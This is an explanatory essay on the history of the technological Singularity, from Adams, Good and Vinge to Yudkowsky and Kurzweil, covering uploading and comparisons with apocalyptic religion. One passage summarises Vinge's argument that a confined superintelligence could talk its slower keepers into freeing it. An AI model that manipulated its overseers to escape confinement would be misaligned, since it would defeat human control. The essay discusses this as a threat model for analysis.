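# The Technological Singularity as the Desire Behind General AI

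## What is the Singularity, and in what sense is it a desire?

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes the human level and transforms life in ways no one can foresee. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, but they never agreed on what would happen. In 2026 senior figures at AI companies began to apply the word to the present. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December he was describing humanity as on "the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) pointed out that the event has no agreed threshold or set date, which helps explain how Altman could make both statements.

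*Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021) makes a claim about the people who expect the Singularity. It calls the Singularity the "guiding metaphysical desire behind the technocratic push to general AI". On this view, a wish to escape death guides the building of general AI, whether or not the builders give it as their reason. Nearly every term in that claim has more than one meaning, so the terms need explaining first.

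### General AI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as playing chess. There is no agreed test for whether a system is general. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared prominent definitions and found that the same system can qualify as AGI under one and fail under another. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade how well and how broadly a system performs, and they rated the leading language models of the time "Emerging AGI", the first level on their scale. A group of thirty-three authors used the abilities of a well-educated adult as the standard and found a "jagged" profile, strong on knowledge and very weak on storing long-term memories. The AI researcher François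 Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, so by his measure a high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence.

Aguilera Briones then tested one claim against the definitions, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported it. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, but that improvement does not settle which definition to use. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many of the definitions also come from the companies that build the systems. Davis adopts a demanding definition, a "self-improving machine" that can find its own methods for every human task. This builds part of the Singularity into the meaning of general AI, and readers who have the ordinary definition in mind will find Davis's link between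 the two less obvious.

A superintelligence is a system that far surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Writers often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticises this habit because it hides the question of what would happen after AGI arrived.

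One account of the Singularity is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. As Chalmers explains the reasoning, if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a machine better than any that people could design, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

An example from Chalmers shows how fast this could go. A machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The successor does the same work in one year, the next machine in six months, and the one after that in three. The total time (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. After ten generations, the machine would be about a thousand times as fast as the original and about 2.6 times as intelligent.

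Chalmers thinks physics would eventually stop this, but probably only at a level far above the human brain. The example also assumes that intelligence is a quantity one can multiply. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that well-known writers on the subject treat intelligence as one-dimensional and barely discuss whether it is. Speed alone may not be enough either. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, asked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

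AI companies now call this process recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides it into three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, and chip production. The software loop would probably close first, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

### Four meanings of one word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". One of them, the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down, is close to the opposite of what most people have in mind. Four meanings matter for the argument about desire.

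**Accelerating change.** Technology helps to produce better technology, so change keeps getting faster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of this view, argues for a "law of accelerating returns", under which technological progress as a whole grows exponentially, at a rate that itself rises. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he adds that growth would stay finite but become steep enough to look vertical to an ordinary human.

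Vinge's Singularity is a prediction horizon, "a point where our models must be discarded". It is compared to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. For Vinge, only an intelligence greater than the human one could cause it, not any number of new gadgets.

**An intelligence explosion.** This is Good's runaway, and Chalmers treats it as the core sense of the word.

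Kurzweil also describes the Singularity as a merger of human thought with technology, after which "our mortality will be in our own hands". Proposed routes include brain implants and uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Davis uses "the Singularity" to mean this merger.

Many authors combine these. Vinge listed close links between people and computers as a possible cause of his horizon. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) argues that all careful accounts share acceleration, a sharp break in history and superintelligence, but separates accounts in which machines become superintelligent from those in which people do. Writers usually present the machine version as a danger and the human version as an end to disease and ageing.

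An argument that works for one meaning of "Singularity" can fail for another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an example in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The method is sound if technology follows smooth curves, which is the strong form of accelerating change. The method is worthless if nobody can foresee what a greater mind will do. And if machines take over the design work, the old curve will be far too slow, because human engineers set its pace.

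People still mix these ideas today. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the Singularity had begun. The published speech, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), cites as evidence that AI now contributes to mathematics, biology and laboratory work. Its main prediction is that science as a whole will speed up, which is accelerating change. Yet Clark also quotes Vinge on discarding our models and titles the speech "Inside the Event Horizon". A person can consistently believe modest versions of both ideas, but evidence of faster science does not by itself show that the future has become unforeseeable, and it has even less to do with uploading.

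This matters for Davis because a wish to live for ever fits the merger well but Vinge's version badly. Vinge names the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, so an engineer who expects an intelligence explosion may also expect to die in it.

### What makes the desire "metaphysical"

Davis calls the desire "metaphysical" because it is a wish for release from the conditions of human life itself, above all from death, rather than for something within a life, such as money or a product that works. Davis also thinks the desire is largely unacknowledged, lies beneath the practical reasons that technologists give, and is not necessarily rational.

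Profit is a different sort of goal. Companies announce and measure it, and they can drop a project that loses money. Someone whose real aim was to escape death would have little reason to stop because of losses, and no product short of the merger would satisfy them. The two motives would therefore lead to different decisions in some cases, but in many others they would lead to the same one, since a chatbot that sells well also pays for more research.

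Unlike a desire, a forecast can turn out to be wrong, and people also forecast things they dread. Altman expressed both a forecast and a desire in his July interview, when he said that the Singularity had arrived and remarked, "I've been waiting for this my whole life". The remark is evidence of his longing, but not of whether the Singularity has arrived. A person can also want the Singularity without wanting to rush it. Sanders reports that Altman called in December for "limits about how fast and how far" AI should be allowed to improve itself.

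Davis says the desire for the Singularity "guides" the development of general AI, but also that it obscures the "personal and political-economic agendas that actually drive" that development. The first claim treats the desire as a cause of decisions, while the second treats it as a cover for the real motives. Both could be true of different people, such as a founder who longs for the Singularity and an investor who finds that longing useful, but each claim would need its own evidence.

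### Four claims and the evidence for each

Much of the debate runs four separate claims together.

| Claim | What it asserts | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | The Singularity will come. | Trends in AI abilities; how far AI speeds up AI research; limits on chips, energy and experiments |
| The hope | People long for it. | Their statements, surveys, and what they do with their own money and time |
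| The guidance claim | That longing steers the building of general AI. | Founding documents, private letters, and decisions that profit or rivalry cannot explain |
| The interest claim | The story benefits particular groups. | Who gains money, power or freedom from regulation when others believe it |

The forecast could come true even if nobody wished for it. Vinge expected that even governments in "deadly fear" of the Singularity would fail to prevent it, because every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever makes it. People who call themselves singularitarians think greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work towards it, and many more hold the broader view called transhumanism, that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. All of them could be sincere in their hope and still have no effect, while companies simply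 pursued revenue and machines never surpassed human intelligence.

The guidance claim can be true even if the forecast is false. Alchemists spent centuries trying to make gold, though they had no means of doing so. The claim requires only that the few people who make the decisions have some hope; the public could be indifferent or afraid. The interest claim doesn't require even that, because a company could raise money on a story that its executives privately think is nonsense.

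The guidance claim is the hardest of the four to test. If the desire is unacknowledged, a founder's silence does not count against it, and a founder's public enthusiasm might be marketing. Davis points to Calico, which the head of Google's investment arm founded in 2013 with the aim of "solving" death. Calico shows that the hope received corporate funding, but not that it shaped Google's work on AI, which had plenty of commercial reasons behind it. Better evidence would be a decision that lost a company money or advantage and made sense only if its leaders wanted the Singularity.

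Critics who argue that the idea of the Singularity serves particular interests often call it an ideology, meaning a set of beliefs that makes an arrangement benefiting some people look natural or necessary. Such beliefs may still be true, so the label does not settle whether the forecast is correct. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a definition of AGI from a company with a stake in the verdict is "not thereby false", though it is less fit to serve as a public standard.

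Another common charge is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and drives society, whatever people choose. Vinge came close to this belief when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". But the forecast need not be deterministic. Chalmers predicts superintelligence only in the absence of "defeaters", which include disasters, deliberate prevention and disinclination. In his version, whether the Singularity comes depends partly on whether anyone still wants to build it.

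## Where did the idea come from?

Several writers arrived at parts of the idea in different ways over about ninety years. They disagreed about what would cause the break in history, and some of them dreaded it. Vernor Vinge looked for precursors only after he had named the Singularity.

### Acceleration before thinking machines

The American historian Henry Adams was among the first to claim that progress speeds up at a measurable rate. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he measured progress by the world's coal output, which he reckoned had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he started with the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer's engines in 1905 and halved it for each earlier decade. This gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes. At that pace, he thought, an American alive in 2000 would control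 unlimited power and be "a sort of God" compared with earlier people. He closed by warning that the human mind "would need to jump" to keep up with the new forces, but he did not imagine thinking machines.

Five years later Adams tried to date the process, in an essay that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. He gave the Mechanical Phase, which began with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The Electric Phase would then last √300, or about seventeen and a half years, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5, or about four years, and bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

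That last date looks prescient now. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat Adams as an overlooked forerunner who expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams wrote that at the limit, thought might stop developing for a very long time, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale". His arithmetic also depends on the unit he chose. If the Mechanical Phase is measured as 3,600 months instead of 300 years, the Electric Phase lasts 60 months, or five years. Adams was open about how loose the method was, and had already written of his law of squares in 1904 that "any other formula would do as well".

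The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to human history in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend, who had helped to develop the electronic computer. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The phrase comes from Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own words. Ulam does not make clear which of them chose the word "singularity".

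Ulam's sentence has nothing to do with machine intelligence either. It follows a remark in which von Neumann worried that people might one day lose interest in science. In his own article on technology, *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in Fortune magazine, von Neumann described a "rapidly maturing crisis" with a geographical and political cause. He argued that industry had always had new territory to expand into, but that the world had become too small and too badly organised for it.

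### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Codebreakers of the Second World War added thinking machines to the idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. I. J. Good, who had been Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, supplied the mechanism, the intelligence explosion. He described it in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), and expected that people would no longer need to work afterwards. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

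Good soon asked how people might build a machine that could start the explosion. In *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), he suggested beginning with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that with much more money the builders could reach the level of a baby, and with a little more, the level of the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

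Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." It then proposes a theory of how the brain works, because Good thought people would have to understand thought better before they could build such a machine. He expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes today's leading systems. In the passage on the intelligence explosion, he calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints the full text, in which Good added that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

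After Good's death, the documentary maker James Barrat went to Virginia to talk to Good's friends. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* connects Good's hope with the Cold War and with Bletchley Park, where computing machines had already helped to defeat one mortal threat. This is Barrat's interpretation, though Good himself later linked the opening sentence to the Cold War. Good wanted to save a species that might destroy itself. His argument does not involve the wish to escape personal mortality, which concerns Davis.

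Good had lost this hope by 1998, when he wrote a short third-person biography of himself to accompany an award. He suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." Nobody read the biography out at the ceremony, and Barrat found it among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

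### Vinge and the opaque wall

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and published the idea the following January in a column for the magazine Omni. The column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, compares the creation of minds greater than ours to the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. Vinge had met the problem as a novelist, and wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war between now and then, because progress would otherwise have made the world unintelligible.

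Vinge returned to this problem ten years later, in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do. They could once place its most extreme results millions of years in the future. Now, Vinge wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it was close. Galactic empires had once seemed to be beyond humans, and now even interplanetary civilisations did. An author who can invent a faster spaceship still can't work out the plans of a character cleverer than any author.

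Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Computers could become "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, perhaps together with their users, could "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The links between people and computers could become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

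Most people now associate the Singularity with the first route, but Vinge gave more space to people working closely with computers and networks, which he called "intelligence amplification". He thought it was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, better tools for group work, and research on connecting electronics to nerves. The internet was developing fastest, and he thought it might bring on the Singularity first. So a person could want the Singularity in Vinge's sense without particularly wanting to build general AI. If the desire for the Singularity does guide companies towards general AI, something else must explain why they chose that route, such as which methods worked and which products sold.

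Vinge also explained why fast progress alone would not amount to a Singularity. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A greater intelligence would run such tests faster still. For Vinge, this shift to a greater intelligence was the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

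Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If human neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if machines cannot think at all, engineers would never automate the most complex design work. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers, and later generations might look back on a golden age, but progress would end. In a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge used the same distinction to separate himself from von Neumann, who in his view had expected technological progress alone to make the future unknowable.

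### A dark paper

Much of Vinge's 1993 paper, subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", is about why survival might be difficult. Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his own argument, which was that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge argued that locking up such a machine would not work. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to free them. He was equally doubtful about building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous model.

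Vinge doubted that extinction was the most frightening outcome, and pointed to how people treat animals. A world of superior minds might still use minds of about human ability as components in larger systems. Some of these minds would be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today.

Even the best outcome troubled Vinge. If people themselves became the superior minds, they could live as long as the universe could be made to last. But a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it had been. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Vinge told Kevin Kelly that someone who became a million times greater would resemble their old self about as much as an adult resembles a fertilised egg. "That's beginning to sound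 like death again," he said. When Kelly answered that it sounded like birth, Vinge agreed, but added that it would still be "the end of Kevin Kelly".

The man who named the Singularity did not think it offered a clear escape from death. This is a problem for any account that builds the wish to escape death into the idea from the start. He still felt some of its attraction, though. While dismissing the dream of an obedient machine, he imagined a universe full of benevolent gods and said that one of his own wishes "might be to become one of them".

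### From prediction to programme

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity, but that people were free to choose some of its initial conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can start. A few of his readers decided to start the Singularity themselves.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated when computers would match the processing power of the brain. Vinge reports that most participants in a 1992 workshop agreed this was ten to forty years away. Moravec also described how a robot surgeon might upload a living mind a little at a time, which let readers imagine being part of that future themselves.

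Many of these readers met on the email list of the Extropians, a strongly libertarian transhumanist group. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, used the list to announce a new essay. His message, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), advertised an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The message is better evidence of his beliefs in 1996 than the essay is, because a reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version of the essay older than one updated in 2000.

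The meaning was "interim" because Yudkowsky had tried to work out the real one and failed. He reasoned that a greater mind might succeed, so the sensible thing to do meanwhile was to create one. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a message he sent that December, he predicted that superhuman "Powers" would be ethical and would not kill people. The Powers would know any objective meaning that human lives had, and if there was none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers broke people up for spare atoms. His desire was certainly metaphysical in the everyday sense, but it was more for an answer than for eternal life.

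In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalled taking a book of Vinge's stories out of the library and reading the sentence about history reaching "a kind of singularity". His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." The forecast changed what he did, and he meant his work to help make it come true. This is unusually direct evidence for the guidance claim, since he was writing to fellow enthusiasts and had no product to sell. But he was also a teenager without a laboratory or much money.

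*LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) announced a new email list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky thought the Extropians talked too much about the distant future and had too few resources to act. He planned to vet new members closely, but was willing to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. The rules also banned debate about whether a future was desirable in principle, which members could take back to the Extropians.

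Yudkowsky (2000) then redefined "Singularitarian" in *The Singularitarian Principles*. An earlier definition had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity, but Yudkowsky wanted the word to mean "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity".

Yudkowsky gave two main reasons for building a superintelligence quickly. First, he expected someone to eventually build either a superintelligence or a weapon able to destroy humanity, probably using nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). He thought it safer for the superintelligence to come first, because a mind can at least have a conscience. Second, about 150,000 people died every day, and any delay would condemn many people then living to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to survive until the superintelligence arrived. So the wish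 to escape death that Davis describes appears in the movement's founding texts, alongside a fear of war much like Good's. But Yudkowsky went beyond both motives. He wrote that even if a superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating it "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying to make something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

*The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set out the technologies and money Eliezer Yudkowsky thought would be needed to reach the Singularity, and proposed an institution to carry out the plan. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in July 2000. It later organised the Singularity Summit, a series of conferences that helped the founders of the AI company DeepMind find an early investor.

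### Yudkowsky's turn

The case for speed rested partly on the belief that a superintelligent machine would also be a good one, which Yudkowsky soon began to doubt. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated it as an open question whether such a mind would be benevolent, and tried to work out how to design one that was. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and said that things had become more complicated. The revision still advised going "as fast as possible", but the argument for doing so was weaker. If a machine will be good only if its designers work out how to make it good, a project that moves too fast may finish the machine before they have.

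Over the following years safety became the main purpose of his work, and the institute later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky also gave up on the word "singularity", which had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". In 2023 he called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. Two years later he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had once wanted to hurry because he believed that machines could become far more intelligent than people, and he now wanted everyone to stop for the same reason.

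### Kurzweil and the wider public

By then the word had moved a long way from Vinge's meaning. As early as 1989, a character in a story quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defined the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that people can't keep up, with no mention of superhuman minds. In a letter to a programming magazine in 2000, which he reposted as *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), Yudkowsky complained that people were once again using the word for things that go to infinity, this time graphs. By his account, it had started as a term for mathematical functions that go to infinity, and Vinge had then used it for the limit of human foresight.

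Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone else to popularize the idea, and he based his case on graphs. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), was largely a survey of AI and its prospects. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) introduced the law of accelerating returns and described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) used the word in its title, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) argued that AI's progress since then had kept his forecasts on track.

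Fisher and Severini call Kurzweil's argument the most ambitious and influential attempt to show that a transformation is inevitable. They trace how he began with the steady improvement of computer chips, extended the pattern to technology as a whole, and finally applied it to the history of the universe from the Big Bang onwards. Kurzweil predicts that intelligence will eventually spread out from Earth and "saturate" the universe, and he calls the Singularity humanity's "destiny". Vinge had said that nobody could see past the Singularity, but Kurzweil described what would follow it, including much that readers might have wished for, such as a way out of death. This probably made his books easier to sell, although he also had a long record as an inventor to recommend him.

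By 2011 a writer in The New Yorker could introduce the Singularity simply as Kurzweil's term, used "in accents both ominous and worshipful", as the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction records. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded Singularity University in Silicon Valley in 2008. Despite its name, it did not grant degrees. It ran courses on rapidly improving technologies for executives and entrepreneurs, and to many of them "the Singularity" must have meant little more than those technologies.

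Vinge spoke there in 2012, according to the list of talks in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. His subject was group minds, which was close to the second of his four routes. He had never treated the Singularity as certain. When the Extropians debated his claims in 1998, he ranked the possible outcomes and put "no Singularity" second, because people might never learn to manage such complex software. In 2007 he gave a talk on the question "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

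## What does it promise, and is it a religion?

Critics who call the Singularity a religion usually mean Kurzweil's version, in which people escape ageing and death. This version is also the closest to the desire Davis writes about.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil places the Singularity near the end of a history of the universe. The history has six epochs, and information takes a new form in each. In the first, it existed only in the structure of atoms and molecules. In the second, carbon compounds became complicated enough to copy themselves, and DNA came to store the information for building living things. In the third, animals evolved brains, which hold information in patterns of neurons. In the fourth, people put information into the design of their tools and eventually into software. Each epoch supplied what the next one needed,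 as DNA did for the evolution of brains and brains did for the design of tools.

The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, in which human intelligence merges with technology. Kurzweil argues for merging by pointing to the brain's weaknesses. Its hundred trillion connections work at once, which makes it good at recognising patterns, but each is several million times slower than an electronic circuit. People also can't copy a skill they have learned into someone else's head. Machines can share what they know almost instantly, and a million of them can join into one and then separate again. Kurzweil compares this joining to falling in love, which he says humans manage only briefly and unreliably.

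People who merged with machines would have the strengths of both. By the end of this century, Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part of human intelligence to be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than an unaided brain. He calls the present human body "version 1.0" and complains that it often fails and needs a lot of maintenance. After the Singularity, he says, there will be no distinction between human and machine, or between physical and virtual reality.

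Kurzweil expects readers to ask what would still be human about such beings. He answers that humans are the species that tries to reach beyond its limits. By that definition, giving up the human body could be a very human thing to do. Someone who thinks being human involves having such a body, or growing old in it, will reject the definition, and data on computer speeds can't settle that disagreement.

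In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy into the best computers physics allows. He calls this the universe waking up. The speed of light would limit how fast this could happen. He thinks there may be a way round that limit, but admits the idea is highly speculative.

Kurzweil is more careful in his claims about death than some of his critics suggest. He writes that people will be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living for ever. He also describes the coming period as "neither utopian nor dystopian", because its technology will also make people better at acting on their destructive impulses.

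### Patterns and uploading

A person whose mind ran on a computer could keep a backup copy of it. But the copy would save that person's life only if it were the same person. Kurzweil, who calls himself a "patternist", believes it would be. *God in the Machine* (O'Gieblyn, 2017), an essay about having once been drawn to transhumanism, quotes his description of consciousness as "a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time". On this view, the body is the hardware the pattern happens to run on, and the pattern could in principle run on something else.

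Everyday life gives patternism some support. The body replaces many of its atoms over the years, and nobody thinks this makes someone a different person. A song also stays the same song when someone copies it from a record to a phone.

The comparison with a song fails when the original person survives. Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain without harming her, and a computer then runs the result. The upload remembers her childhood and believes that it is her. The woman goes home and dies some years later. Chalmers discussed a case like this in his paper on the Singularity and thought it natural to say that the upload was someone else. If that is right, she would not survive as the upload even if the scan destroyed her brain.

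Chalmers was more hopeful about uploading a mind gradually. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After a hundred months nothing of the original is left, but the patient did not obviously die in any one month. Moravec's scenario of a robot surgeon who uploads a mind a little at a time relies on the same reasoning. A sceptic can reply that some deaths are gradual too, and that the patient may have died even if we can't name the month. The argument also assumes that the circuits would be conscious, which philosophers still dispute.

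The promised return of the dead is also based on patternism. Both Moravec and Kurzweil have suggested that future minds could simulate dead people so accurately that the simulations would be as good as the originals. Kurzweil hopes to do something like this for his father, whose papers he has kept. But papers and other people's memories contain far less information than a brain does, so a person could accept uploading and still think a reconstructed father would be only a good likeness.

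O'Gieblyn points out that a pattern is not a soul but satisfies the same longing. People who believe in either can think some essential part of them will outlast the body.

### Which parts need general AI?

Much of what Kurzweil promises depends on technologies other than general AI. Ageing is mainly a problem for biology. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology in the 2020s to produce almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. Uploading would need scanners able to record whatever makes a person who they are and a computer able to run the recording, but nobody would have to build a general AI first. A working upload would itself be a kind of general AI, because a computer would be doing everything the person's mind could do.

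General AI matters to Kurzweil's plan for two reasons. First, he wants people to merge with machines and gain the full powers of machine intelligence, which a better memory chip would not give them. Second, a very intelligent machine could do the research for the rest of the plan. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. If someone could build minds like that, it might make sense to do so before working directly on ageing or brain scanning.

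In 2005 Kurzweil thought general AI and uploading would come largely from the same brain research. He expected better scanners to show how each of the brain's several hundred regions worked, so that engineers could copy the principles into software. The same scans would bring uploading closer. Instead, companies build today's leading AI systems by training artificial neural networks, mostly on text, computer code and images. This doesn't require a map of anyone's brain, and companies have come much closer to general AI without learning how to upload a person.

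This makes Davis's claim harder to apply to an AI company. If its founders want to live for ever, very little of their daily work contributes directly to that goal, and they have to hope that the finished machine will achieve it. But the idea of an intelligence explosion encourages that hope.

### The comparison with apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to the beliefs that Moravec and Kurzweil popularized. Strictly, an apocalypse is a text in which God reveals something hidden, such as the Book of Revelation, though most people now use the word for the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. Believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found scientific versions of all three in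 popular books on robotics and AI.

He took the comparison further in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), which draws on Revelation, the letters of Paul and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra. The main parallels are these:

| | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the present | Forces of evil make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget, and mortal |
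| What will end it | God will soon defeat evil | Machine intelligence will soon overtake the human mind |
| Why it is certain | It is part of God's plan | Evolution and technology lead to it |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world, and later a universe that thinks |
| New bodies | Glorified bodies like those of angels | Robot bodies, and later virtual ones |
| The dead | They rise again | Future minds simulate them |

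Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that paradise comes in two stages in both stories. In one Christian version, Jesus rules on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem replaces the old world. Moravec expected that robots would first give people an easy life on Earth, which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, and that people would give up biological life later.

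These parallels are much closer than a general similarity between two hopeful stories, but some are looser than the table makes them look. People in both accounts may feel alienated, but they want quite different problems fixed. In Revelation the problem is injustice. Powerful people persecute the faithful, and God judges them for it. Kurzweil's chapter is mostly concerned with slow neurons and unreliable organs, and nobody faces judgement.

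O'Gieblyn, who grew up in a church that expected Christ to return soon, was attracted by the absence of judgement. She had begun to lose her faith at Bible school because she could not understand how a good and all-powerful God could allow so much suffering. Transhumanism gave her a story of redemption without that problem, because if human beings have to find their own way to paradise, there is no God to blame when the route is slow and painful.

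Scholars also disagree about whether believers in uploading despise the body. Geraci thinks their outlook is dualist, meaning that they separate mind from body, value the mind, and see the body as holding it back. Other critics go further and compare them with the Gnostics, members of ancient religious movements who often regarded the body as a prison for a divine spark. Oliver Krüger, another scholar of religion, argued against this comparison in *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* (2005). In his view, writers such as Moravec judge the body by its performance, as an engineer would judge a machine, and conclude that it is out of date, not that it is evil. Krüger traces this attitude to utilitarianism, to cybernetics (the science of control and communication in animals and machines) and to the modern belief in progress.

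Kurzweil's chapter fits Krüger's account well, since Kurzweil's complaints about the body concern its speed, bandwidth and maintenance. A Gnostic and a patternist might both be glad to leave the body behind, but the patternist could be persuaded to stay if the body were good enough. Some of the writers Geraci studied don't want to leave at all. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

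### Do the believers accept the label?

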